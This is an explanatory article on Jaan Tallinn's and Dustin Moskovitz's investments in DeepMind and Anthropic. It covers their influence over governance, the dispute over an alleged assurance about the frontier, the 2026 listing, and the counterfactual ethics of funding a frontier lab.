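# Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz as investors in frontier AI labs, and their second thoughts

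## The two investors and their stakes, from DeepMind to Anthropic's stock market listing

Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are technology billionaires who bought shares in companies building advanced artificial intelligence despite fearing what it might do. Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, the internet calling service. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later Asana, which makes software for managing work. Tallinn was an early backer of DeepMind, a British AI company that Google later bought. In May 2021 he led the first large funding round of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot Claude, and Moskovitz also invested in that round. DeepMind and Anthropic both became frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI models of their time.

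Both men gave safety as a reason for investing. Tallinn hoped to steer the companies towards safety. He also wanted "to displace money that doesn't care", he told Semafor in 2023 (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*). Moskovitz says that he and his wife invested in Anthropic "to promote safety". A successful investment would also give its owner more money to spend on making AI safe. Since 2023 both men have voiced second thoughts, which can be of different kinds. An investor can doubt that the strategy worked without regretting the investment, and he can want governments to halt or slow AI development whatever he thinks about his shares.

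### Where the money came from

By Semafor's account Tallinn made his fortune selling Skype in 2009. In March of that year he also had the conversation that turned him towards AI. He had been a sceptic about the danger until he spent four hours in a San Francisco airport restaurant with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of machines more intelligent than people. By 2011 Tallinn put the chance of human extinction through an AI catastrophe at a double-digit percentage, according to Деловые ведомости's *WSJ о Яне Таллинне* (2026), an article about a Wall Street Journal profile of him. (Деловые ведомости is the Russian-language edition of Äripäev, Estonia's business daily.)

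Through MIRI, Tallinn also met many of the field's leading researchers, including Dario Amodei, who later became Anthropic's chief executive. Tallinn went on to co-found the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, and spent years funding projects meant to make AI safer. By 2023 he had also invested more than $100 million in more than 100 start-ups, only a few of which were AI labs.

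Moskovitz studied economics at Harvard before working full-time at Facebook from 2004, and he was chief executive of Asana until 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's biography, *Dustin Moskovitz*. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, founded the philanthropic organisation Good Ventures and are the main funders of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that became Coefficient Giving in late 2025. The grantmaker has long counted the risks of advanced AI among its causes. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, describe it as one of the largest funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which uses of money and time do the most good.

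The fullest recent account of Moskovitz's view of AI is a New York Times profile from the day of Anthropic's listing, which describes him as having been "both intrigued and troubled" by AI for years. Matrice Jacobine (2026) reproduced the profile's opening on the discussion site LessWrong, in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

### How start-up funding works

A young company usually raises money by creating new shares and selling them in rounds. Investors label the larger rounds by letter, so a start-up's first large round is its Series A, the next is its Series B, and so on. One investor normally leads the round, negotiating the price and terms with the company and often investing the most. Other investors can then join the deal. The company's valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares.

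Every new funding round shrinks the percentage that earlier investors own, because the total number of shares grows while theirs stays the same. Investors call this dilution. If an investor owns 10% of a company, and the company then sells enough new shares to make up a fifth of the enlarged total, the investor's stake falls to 8%. Dilution need not make anyone poorer, since the new buyers may be paying a much higher price per share, but over many rounds an early backer of a fast-growing company can end up with a small percentage of a very large one.

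A company's shares are hard to sell until it joins a stock exchange. This illiquidity means that a person can be very rich on paper but have little of that wealth available to spend or give away. An initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of shares to the general public, makes the shares much easier to sell, though often after a delay. Shares may come with votes, and an investor may also negotiate a seat on the board or the right to send a board observer, who attends meetings but has no vote. Moskovitz was a board observer at Anthropic.

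### DeepMind and OpenAI

Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, which was founded in 2010, and sat on its board. Google bought the company in 2014, and press reports at the time put the price between $400 million and about $650 million. Tallinn's own investment and return are harder to establish. The sale ended his first stake in a frontier lab after about four years. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group.

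OpenAI's backers, who included Elon Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman, set it up as a nonprofit, so early supporters donated money and got no shares. Tallinn offered to pay for safety research there and met regularly with Amodei, who had joined from Google and become a central figure in the work on large language models that led to ChatGPT. Semafor reports that Tallinn ultimately put no money into OpenAI.

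Moskovitz gave to OpenAI through Open Philanthropy, which announced a $30 million grant in 2017, spread over three years. Holden Karnofsky, the grantmaker's co-founder, sat on OpenAI's board from that year until 2021. The grant gave Moskovitz no claim on OpenAI's later value. He fell out with its leaders as it became more of a business, according to the Times profile that Matrice Jacobine excerpted.

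### Anthropic's first two rounds

Several OpenAI employees shared that complaint. In late 2020 a group that included Amodei and his sister Daniela left to start Anthropic. Mathews and Goldman write that the group left partly because they thought OpenAI, under its chief executive Sam Altman, was concentrating on products at the expense of safety research.

Accounts differ on who then approached whom. Semafor reports that Tallinn heard during the pandemic that Amodei was leaving to found a company and contacted him immediately; Tallinn declined to say what they discussed. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), a Russian-language retelling of a Forbes profile, reports instead that Amodei was looking for investors in early 2021 and turned to Tallinn among others. Both could be right. Tallinn, who had known Amodei for years, may well have called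 when he heard about the departure, and Amodei may have come back to him some weeks later to ask for money. The difference has some bearing on how hard Anthropic had to look for its first investors, and "among others" suggests that Amodei was not relying on Tallinn alone.

The Series A came to $124 million. MergerLinks' *Jaan Tallinn led a $124m Series A funding round in Anthropic*, an entry in a database of corporate deals, names Tallinn as the lead and gives four further investors:

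- Dustin Moskovitz
- James McClave
- Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google
- the Center for Emerging Risk Research, an organisation now called Polaris Ventures

Smaller investors also took part. Amodei said in the announcement that the company expected "to concentrate on research in the immediate term", so the investors were funding a laboratory with no product to sell. Tallinn led the round but did not take a board seat himself.

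Money from FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, arrived in the following round, though people sometimes mistakenly add FTX to this list. Bankman-Fried was another donor with ties to effective altruism. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site and reference wiki for the movement, he led Anthropic's Series B, which raised $580 million. Two of his close colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also took part, as did McClave, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Tallinn. Tallinn therefore invested in Anthropic at least twice. Moskovitz is not listed among the Series B investors.

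FTX invested $500 million, four times the entire Series A. If all of it went into the Series B, it made up about 86% of that round. The exchange collapsed in November 2022, and in 2024 the people winding it up sold the Anthropic stake for $884 million to help repay customers. That was 77% more than FTX had paid, but a small fraction of what the same shares would have fetched two years later.

Much larger investors followed. By early 2023 Google had invested $300 million. In March 2025 the venture capital firm Lightspeed led a $3.5 billion round, 28 times the size of the Series A, that valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion. By the time of the listing Anthropic had more than 400 venture investors, according to figures cited in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

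### The listing of November 2026

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, which a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. On 18 November it set the price at $83 a share, above the range it had proposed, and trading began on Nasdaq the next day.

The offering raised $81.3 billion, beating the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June. The underwriters, the banks that ran the sale, then exercised a right to buy additional shares, which brought the total to about $93.5 billion. The figure of $107.3 billion in *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (Stanciuc, 2026) includes a private placement, a sale of shares to selected buyers outside the public offering.

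Reports of the company's value vary even more, mainly because the share price moved so much in two days. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) gives a closing price of $97.17 and a closing value of $1.27 trillion, which implies roughly 13.1 billion shares. Multiplying that count by the other prices gives the approximate values below.

| Moment | Share price | Value of the company |
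|---|---|---|
| Offer price, 18 November | $83 | about $1.08 trillion |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | about $1.46 trillion |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | $1.27 trillion |
| Afternoon of 20 November | about $85 | about $1.1 trillion |

ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which fits the opening price. Cameron also writes that the valuation briefly passed $2 trillion. With 13.1 billion shares, that would require a share price above $150, so the figure may come from a broader count that includes employees' stock options. The offer price and the Friday price nearly agree, and they are safer guides to what an early investor's stake is worth. Even at the lower price, Anthropic is worth almost 18 times what Lightspeed's round implied 20 months earlier.

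Estonian rich lists reflect Tallinn's gain. In September 2026 Деловые ведомости's *В портфеле лидера ТОПа самых богатых есть инвестиции* (2026) reported Äripäev's estimate of his wealth as €10.3 billion, the paper's first estimate to include his Anthropic shares. On the morning of the listing, Деловые ведомости's *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (2026) raised the estimate to €15.5 billion (roughly $17–18 billion). This figure covers everything he owns, though the list's compilers told Äripäev's radio programme that Anthropic accounts for most of it.

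As a rough ceiling, Tallinn would own about 1.6% of Anthropic if the entire estimate were the company's stock. He led its first big funding round, but Amazon and Google, which invested far more money later, hold stakes worth about $316 billion combined. Companies going public in the United States have to name shareholders who own more than 5%. Tallinn's holding is well below that, so outsiders have to rely on journalists' estimates, which also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's shares fell about 12% between the Thursday close and Friday afternoon, which would take nearly $2 billion off a $15 billion holding.

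The public figures for Moskovitz's stake are even vaguer. The New York Times expected his early investment to be worth billions once trading began. He has moved Anthropic shares into a nonprofit. A listing does not let every shareholder sell immediately. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, according to ABC News.

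## What influence the stakes gave them over the companies

Tallinn's idea of displacing careless money assumes that a start-up decides roughly how much it wants to raise, so a dollar from one investor is a dollar it need not take from another. If a worried investor supplies the money instead, the company gains an owner who will not press it to release products faster. That owner can also find out what the managers are planning, argue with them and perhaps vote on what they do. If each of these steps works, the company acts more cautiously than it otherwise would have, for instance by delaying a release for more testing.

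A patient shareholder may do some good by taking the place of a pushy one. But stopping managers from doing something they want takes power, and a minority shareholder usually has little.

| Channel | What it can compel | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Board seat | A vote on the company's biggest decisions, including who runs it | The other directors can outvote one member, whose legal duty is to the company and not to a particular investor |
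| Board observer | Access to meetings and papers, if a contract grants it | No vote, and the board can usually hold sensitive discussions without the observer |
| Voting shares | A say in electing directors and approving mergers | A small holding rarely changes a result, and dilution makes it smaller |
| Private advice | Nothing | Managers can ignore it |
| Informal assurance | Nothing, in most cases | Managers can change course, or remember the conversation differently |

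The lead investor in an early round can sometimes negotiate extra rights, such as a veto over certain decisions. These terms would normally appear in a contract called the investors' rights agreement. Anthropic's was still private in October 2026, as the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026).

### DeepMind and the sale to Google

Tallinn's strongest formal position was at DeepMind, where he was a director as well as a shareholder. When Google bought the company in 2014, press reports said DeepMind's founders had insisted on an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder, later said the terms also prohibited military and intelligence uses.

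Outsiders could not check either condition. Google never said publicly who sat on the ethics board or what it decided. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give them more independence, but according to press reports Google ended those talks in 2021 without agreeing to one. In 2025 Google revised its company-wide principles to drop a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. That pledge was separate from the terms of the DeepMind sale, but its removal suggests that a large company can easily withdraw a promise that outsiders cannot enforce.

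It is unclear how much Tallinn had to do with the conditions, but the sale left him with no shares to vote. An investor who wants lasting influence over a start-up faces the risk that a much larger company will buy it, and any conditions attached to the sale then depend on the buyer's willingness to keep them.

### Anthropic's board

Tallinn passed up a seat on Anthropic's board and instead argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy. Tallinn told Semafor that he wanted "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about". Muehlhauser joined the board. His job also tied him to Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, but as a director he owed his duty to Anthropic.

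Muehlhauser, whom Tallinn had picked to represent his worries, left the board in May 2024. By October 2026 the outside directors were Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis; Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official; and Yasmin Razavi, a venture capitalist. None of them came from the field of AI safety, as Muehlhauser had, though Narasimhan and Liddell sat on the board's safety and risk committee.

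Moskovitz's own role as an observer was weaker than Muehlhauser's, though such access can matter in a small company whose founders respect their backers.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders' votes

Anthropic's main protection against commercial pressure is its legal structure. It is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for its listing, gives that purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

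This duty gives an early investor a little leverage. Delaware allows shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation to sue over the balancing duty if they hold at least $2 million of its stock, and Tallinn's holding is far above that. But a lawsuit would be hard to win, because the law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could have approved. It also lets them conclude that building more powerful models serves the public purpose.

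The second layer is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to choose some of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* dates the Trust to the close of the company's Series C in 2023. The Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that carries no right to profits but lets the trustees elect and remove directors. Under the original plan, the Trust would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The board has since grown to seven, and the Trust has had the right to elect four of its members since February 2026, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

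Neither Tallinn nor Moskovitz has any evident power over the trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors "in consultation with Anthropic". The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty at the time of the listing.

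The Trust had the right to elect most of the board, but it did not have a working majority when loops described the structure on 7 October 2026. One of its four seats had been vacant since May, so it had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. If the six had split evenly, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would normally have had the deciding vote.

Ordinary shareholders have even less control than this division of seats suggests. Before the listing, holders of preferred stock, the kind that venture investors usually buy, together elected one director. Now the general shareholder vote elects the three directors whom the Trust does not choose, but a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of that vote. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's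 warning that holders of the publicly traded Class A stock "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

If Tallinn owns 1.6% of Anthropic, the rough ceiling calculated earlier, and all his shares carry votes, he would have little more than 1% of the general vote. Even if every other Class A shareholder sided with him, the founders could outvote them. The one exception is that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their special share, its votes divide in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Shareholders would then get real power over the minority of seats, but slowly, because, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, directors would serve staggered three-year terms.

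These rules were partly meant to limit the influence of profit-seeking investors, and in one respect they do. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, by Zinner's figures, but their shares carry no general vote. The rules also deny influence to investors who want more caution. If Tallinn and Moskovitz helped at this level, it was probably by being early owners who would not object to giving up control, though no public evidence shows how much that mattered.

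Nobody yet knows how the Trust would fare in a serious dispute with management. OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He was back four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). Anthropic's trustees are better insulated from investors than a board that investors elect, but they would still need staff to be willing to keep working after a chief executive was dismissed.

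### A disputed assurance about the frontier

The sharpest argument about what the early investors got for their money concerns a private conversation between Amodei and Moskovitz. Forum comments from 2024 onwards refer to a since-deleted post about what Amodei said in it. One commenter, who reports having seen the post before it was deleted, says Moskovitz earnestly believed that Anthropic had an explicit policy of not advancing the AI frontier. This is second-hand evidence of Moskovitz's belief, and weaker still as evidence of what Amodei said.

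Another commenter said that a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022 had left a similar but more detailed impression. The commenter understood that Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling (building larger models with more computing power) and would train models at or beyond the frontier to study their safety. But it would release only its second-best models to the public, and would wait for a competitor to move first. Unnamed sources also claim that Nishad Singh of FTX had understood Amodei the same way Moskovitz did.

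The two fuller accounts describe different policies. A company that promised only to hold back its releases could still train the world's most capable model and keep it in the laboratory, which a promise never to advance the frontier would forbid. Anthropic's early behaviour fits the policy of holding back releases. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and did not release it until the following year, and Tallinn told Semafor that the company had waited to deal with safety concerns. Whatever Amodei had said, the restraint that his listeners described had ended by March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as outperforming its peers on most common tests.

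What is known of Anthropic's response is also second-hand. Some employees told one of the commenters that the company had never made an explicit commitment, and that holding back might have been something it was generally trying to do at the time. That defence is reasonable, because people often hear a statement of intent as a promise, especially when they want one, and it is hard to imagine a company raising billions of dollars while binding itself to sell inferior products.

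Critics point out that Anthropic told other investors it expected the leading companies to get too far ahead for anyone to catch up, which they see as incompatible with the assurance. The two could be compatible, because a company can be far ahead of new entrants without ever releasing anything better than its closest rival's product. This argument is less convincing if "anyone" in the pitch included OpenAI.

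Whether Amodei misled anyone matters less for judging the investment strategy than what Moskovitz could do about it. If Moskovitz relied on an unwritten understanding, he could not enforce it once Anthropic's plans changed. A contract might have specified which models Anthropic could release and how to measure whether a rival was ahead, but there is no evidence that anyone signed one. In his statement to the Times, which Matrice Jacobine reproduced, Moskovitz contrasts promoting safety with "racing". That is consistent with his having believed such an assurance, though he does not mention one there.

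### "Plan A failed"

Tallinn had given up on this part of the strategy by April 2023, less than two years after the Series A, when he told Semafor that "Plan A failed." He complained of a "dissonance" between the labs' private concern about AI and their public efforts to avoid doing anything about it. He was disappointed that Anthropic and the other labs he had funded had not signed that spring's open letter calling for a pause. His complaint about dissonance implies that he had access, since he knew what people at the labs thought in private, but he could not turn their worry into public action.

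In the same interview he called Anthropic "way more safety conscious" than any other lab he had seen. He credited it with delaying Claude and with Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow written principles. But he said of working with such dangerous technology, "I'm not sure if anyone should be." His praise is compatible with his doubt, because the most careful company in a race may still be moving too fast. He questioned the strategy but did not say he regretted the investment.

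It is also unclear how much credit Tallinn could claim for Anthropic's caution. The company's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, so they would probably have held Claude back regardless of who owned the shares. Because Tallinn picked people who already agreed with him, his influence is very hard to separate from his choice of company.

Later critics doubt that even the founders' own caution has survived. A long critique that circulated among effective altruists in late 2025 argues that people put too much faith in Anthropic's formal structure, and that the need to raise money and keep up with competitors drives its decisions. It cites the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published rules on the safeguards that increasingly capable models require. The October 2023 version committed the company to plan its finances so that it could afford to pause training. According to the critique,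 later versions dropped that commitment without any announcement. The critique also speculates that unpublished agreements might stop the Trust's directors from firing the chief executive. The policy change is better evidence because anyone can compare the versions, and it weakened the kind of commitment that a worried investor would most want. The critic still considers the other frontier labs worse.

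Early investors lose influence partly because the company has already spent their money and is looking for new funding. In a 2025 memo about taking investment from Gulf states, Amodei acknowledged that the implicit promise of future funding could give such backers "some soft power". Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its listing and the accompanying private sale, more than 900 times what it raised in the Series A. Several of its largest investors also supply its chips or computing capacity, under contracts that set conditions for payments and financing. Zinner cautions that there is no evidence these suppliers have used their contracts to pressure the company. But Anthropic still needs what they provide, while it no longer needs anything from Tallinn or Moskovitz.

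By the time of the listing, former allies had openly split with Anthropic. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers he knows think it is the company most likely to get everyone killed. On the day trading began, more than 100 protesters, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic in September over safety, gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI by themselves. Former employees and others familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people.

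Adler was reporting other people's opinions, and protesters are not a representative sample of the field. The accounts from inside the company are stronger evidence, though Nolan had only five. Anthropic maintains that it has not changed course. A spokesperson told Nolan that it wants to create "a race to the top on safety", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and its competitors have to match its standards. On that theory, Anthropic has to stay at the frontier to do any good, which is nearly the opposite of what Moskovitz reportedly thought he had been told.

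Both investors now make their case largely from outside. Moskovitz has posted his worries about the company's speed on social media. Tallinn told the BBC in December 2026 that AI training needs to stop (Dina, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, 2026). He called the US government's decision to block the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models a step in the right direction.

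## Whether Anthropic would have been funded anyway, and what the profits pay for

An investor with little influence over a lab may still have reasons to own part of it. If the company would have raised the same money elsewhere, his investment does little to speed up AI, and he can spend the profits on making AI safer. Tallinn defended his record along these lines in a 2025 LessWrong discussion. He roughly summed up his policy as "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety", and said he was open to improving it.

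He wrote that any improvement would have to account for the fact that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, that his giving grows with his wealth, and that the world needs that giving more if AI progresses quickly.

Tallinn thinks his critics wrongly assume that AI would have arrived much more slowly, or not at all, without his money. He thinks that if he had declined to invest, venture capital firms would probably have funded Anthropic from the start, as they funded several other companies founded by people who left OpenAI.

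His point about fast progress is sound as an argument for hedging. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that a stake in an AI lab will be worth $90 million if progress is fast and $10 million if it is slow. An ordinary investment will be worth $50 million either way, which is also the average value of the AI stake. But if a dollar does three times as much good when progress is fast, the AI stake does 40% more good on average.

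A donor can get a similar hedge without funding a new lab by buying shares in Google or the chipmaker Nvidia from another investor, which gives those companies no new money. Anthropic's early shares have grown far more in value than either company's, but that is an argument about returns rather than hedging. The case for funding a new lab therefore rests mostly on the claim that someone else would have funded it anyway.

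Tallinn was uneasy about this at the time. He told Semafor that in 2021 he thought it was great to have a lab focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation". He meant growth in the number of organisations competing to build advanced AI, which can push rivals to move faster even when the newcomer is careful.

### How easily Anthropic could have found other investors

Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp and a critic of Anthropic, put the opposing case to Tallinn in the same discussion. Ellen thought the company would have found it harder to start without Tallinn and Moskovitz, especially if the wider AI safety community had also refused to support it. He acknowledged that a refusal would have alienated the founders and that the community would have lost influence and profits, but he still thought it would have been better to coordinate against starting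 another lab.

Tallinn replied that Anthropic would certainly have raised as much money anyway, perhaps even at a better valuation. As he understood it, the founders took money from people like him because they did not want venture capitalists' pursuit of profit to shape their early strategy. Ellen then accepted that by 2021 Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars from venture capitalists.

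Later events mostly support Tallinn, though less firmly than he put it. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist co-founded, raised $1 billion in 2024 without a product, but by then ChatGPT had made investors eager to fund AI labs. A closer comparison is Adept, co-founded by a former OpenAI vice-president, which raised $65 million from venture investors in the spring of 2022, about half of Anthropic's Series A. Anthropic's own early history provides little evidence, because donors with ties to effective altruism led its first two rounds. Venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic in 2021, but they might have invested less, or later, or asked for a product sooner.

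If other investors would have asked Anthropic for a product sooner, then Tallinn's money did some of what he wanted. But he could only have displaced careless investors if they were ready to fill the round. Even then, a venture firm that misses out on one AI company can put its money into a competitor.

### Investment as endorsement

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money and for his work on decision theory, turned down an invitation to invest in the same round, which he says valued Anthropic at $1 billion. He did not want to signal that starting another AI lab was a good idea, or that Anthropic's leaders were likely to be careful enough. He also did not want to add to the risk himself or become biased in the company's favour. His doubts about Amodei's views on safety came from Amodei's private document "The Big Blob of Compute", whose ideas Amodei has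 since discussed in public.

According to Wei Dai, Anthropic invited a number of people from effective altruism and related circles to invest, apparently to gain their implicit endorsement. He considered whether it might have wanted their oversight instead. But as he recalls, small investors' money was to go through a special-purpose vehicle, a company that pools investments, whose manager would hold the votes. If he remembers correctly, this would be consistent with Anthropic wanting endorsement more than oversight, at least from its smaller backers, though the arrangement is common among start-ups.

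An endorsement could have mattered most in hiring. Another participant in these discussions argued that most of Anthropic's early staff joined because people concerned about safety seemed to approve of it. Nolan reports that most early employees came from the AI safety community, but she attributes this to the company's founding mission, and some may have joined to work with the founders. Tallinn thought it plausible that pointing to "aligned" investors had helped with early recruitment, though he was unsure. A venture firm could have replaced his money far more easily than his reputation, so if his investment affected how fast Anthropic grew, it was more likely through the people who trusted his judgement than through the $124 million.

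Ellen also worried that investing in a company makes it socially harder to criticise it later. He suggested that investors with doubts publish them before investing, so that engineers considering a job there would know what to watch for. Tallinn agreed that an investment can look like approval. This had made him hesitate in 2021, and he had discussed it with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI around that time. But of a world in which he had declined to invest, he wrote, "i don't see it being obviously better", adding that the difference might still become apparent.

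Owning shares does not seem to have silenced Tallinn, who publicly criticised the labs within two years of the Series A. But his case shows little about other shareholders, because people who keep quiet to protect an investment rarely say that they are doing so.

### If similar investors all decide the same way

Tallinn conceded that, from the perspective of functional decision theory (FDT), it was fair to ask why someone afraid of AI would invest in it. Under FDT, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of every decision process like its own. Tallinn uses the term loosely, to mean judging a policy that similar people might all follow instead of a single act. An investor may correctly believe that others will fund a lab if he declines. But if ten investors all believe this about one another, they may together fund a lab that nobody else would have funded.

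Tallinn had cited Wei Dai's refusal as an example of such reasoning, but Wei Dai objected. He said he was very confused about how to apply these theories in practice and relied mostly on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. He doubted that one person's choice reveals much about another's, because people differ in their appetite for risk, their ethics and their intuitions about AI. He suggested that the group of decision-makers who truly choose alike might include little more than copies of himself in other possible universes. Tallinn apologised for misdescribing his view, but still thought the two of them plausibly belonged to the same group.

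Wei Dai's caution about the theory seems right, but the worry about policies does not depend on the theory, because wealthy people in a small community influence one another in ordinary ways. Moskovitz reportedly invested on the advice of Karnofsky, whose wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president. A well-known lead investor can also reassure others who are considering a round. So it is reasonable to ask what would have happened if the whole circle had stayed out, as well as if Tallinn alone had.

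### A worked example

An illustration with invented figures makes it easier to see how much depends on the counterfactual. Suppose an investor's profits pay for safety work worth 10 units of good, beyond what he could have funded by investing elsewhere. The lab's existence does 50 units of harm. There is a probability *p* that other people would have funded the lab if he had declined, in which case the harm would have happened anyway. The net value of his investment is then:

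10 − 50(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.9 the result is +5, at 0.8 it is zero, and at 0.7 it is −5. Nobody looking back at a 2021 funding round can reliably tell a 90% chance from a 70% chance, yet that difference determines whether the investment was a good idea.

The other assumptions matter just as much. The table changes one of them at a time.

| Assumption | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
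| Original example | +5 | 0 | −5 |
| Endorsing the lab does a further 3 units of harm | +2 | −3 | −8 |
| The safety work is worth only 5 | 0 | −5 | −10 |
| The lab prevents 20 units of harm instead of causing 50 | +12 | +14 | +16 |

The harm done by endorsing Anthropic is a problem for Tallinn because it does not shrink as *p* rises. Even if venture capitalists were certain to fund Anthropic, worried researchers could have taken his investment as a sign that it was a good place to work. In this example, if the endorsement did more than 10 units of harm, the investment would be a mistake whatever other investors would have done.

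The calculation changes again for a group. Three like-minded investors might each pay for 10 units of safety work. If one declines, the other two will almost certainly make up the money, so each puts *p* at 0.95 and expects a net benefit of 7.5. But if all three decline, the chance that outsiders step in might be only 0.3. By investing, the three together would then do 30 units of good and 35 of expected harm, for a total of −5, although each thought he was doing good.

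This does not always count against investing. Each investor adds to the group's safety spending, but the lab can do its harm only once. With a 0.7 chance of outside funding, the three investors' combined total is +15. Venture capitalists are outside the group, so Tallinn's claim about them is the right kind of answer to the criticism he conceded. If he is right about them, the concession does fairly little to weaken his case.

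If the lab makes the world safer, an investor does more good when nobody else would have funded it. An employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 defended it in the LessWrong discussion as an extraordinarily good way to help AI go well, and said he would have quit long ago if he thought otherwise. On that view, Tallinn has nothing to excuse, but he deserves less credit if Anthropic could easily have raised the money elsewhere.

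Tallinn's own position is closer to sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether an action does more good than harm. An investor might think there is a 60% chance that the lab does 50 units of harm and a 40% chance that it prevents 50. The expected harm is then only 10 units, and the investment comes out ahead at any *p* above zero. But the investor still runs a large risk of having helped to cause something terrible. "Sign uncertainty sucks", Tallinn wrote. He could not recall a start-up outside AI that had worried him in this way. He thinks venture capitalists tend to dismiss the danger of AI partly because they start with such a strong belief that start-ups do good.

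The same uncertainty affects the grants. Wei Dai, when asked, said he did not regret missing a return of about 350 times the investment, partly because he finds it hard to identify people to fund who will not end up doing more harm than good. He had often regretted directing resources to others. A donor with his doubts should put a low value on future safety spending, which makes the investment that pays for it harder to justify.

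### What the money has paid for so far

Very little of the safety funding associated with either man can have come from selling Anthropic shares. When another participant in the 2025 discussion asked Tallinn whether he had taken any profits out of the company, he replied that illiquidity was "a big constraint" on his philanthropy. He said his policy of investing in start-ups and redistributing the gains does not work too well if powerful AI arrives very soon. This is a serious problem for the hedge, because fast progress makes the shares more valuable but also leaves less time to sell them and use the money.

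Tallinn has still given away substantial sums. Grants listed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes much of his giving, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. He said about half of his philanthropy does not appear on that list, so his total for 2024 may have been around $80 million. SFF divides the available money by combining its evaluators' estimates of how much good additional funding would do at each organisation, so more money would tend to enlarge many grants at once. Tallinn said cryptocurrency prices and illiquidity limited the amounts, which suggests he was giving from other assets while his Anthropic stake grew on paper.

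Moskovitz has gone further in committing his stake. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) reports that he and Tuna moved Anthropic shares worth $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle that will reinvest the returns. The $500 million must be a later valuation, not what Moskovitz paid, because the whole Series A raised only $124 million.

Any estimate of the shares' current value depends on the date of the $500 million valuation. The shares would have been about 0.8% of Anthropic at the company's $61.5 billion valuation in March 2025, or under 0.3% at its $183 billion valuation that September. At the roughly $1.1 trillion valuation on the second day of the listing, those stakes would be worth about $9 billion and $3 billion, before accounting for dilution.

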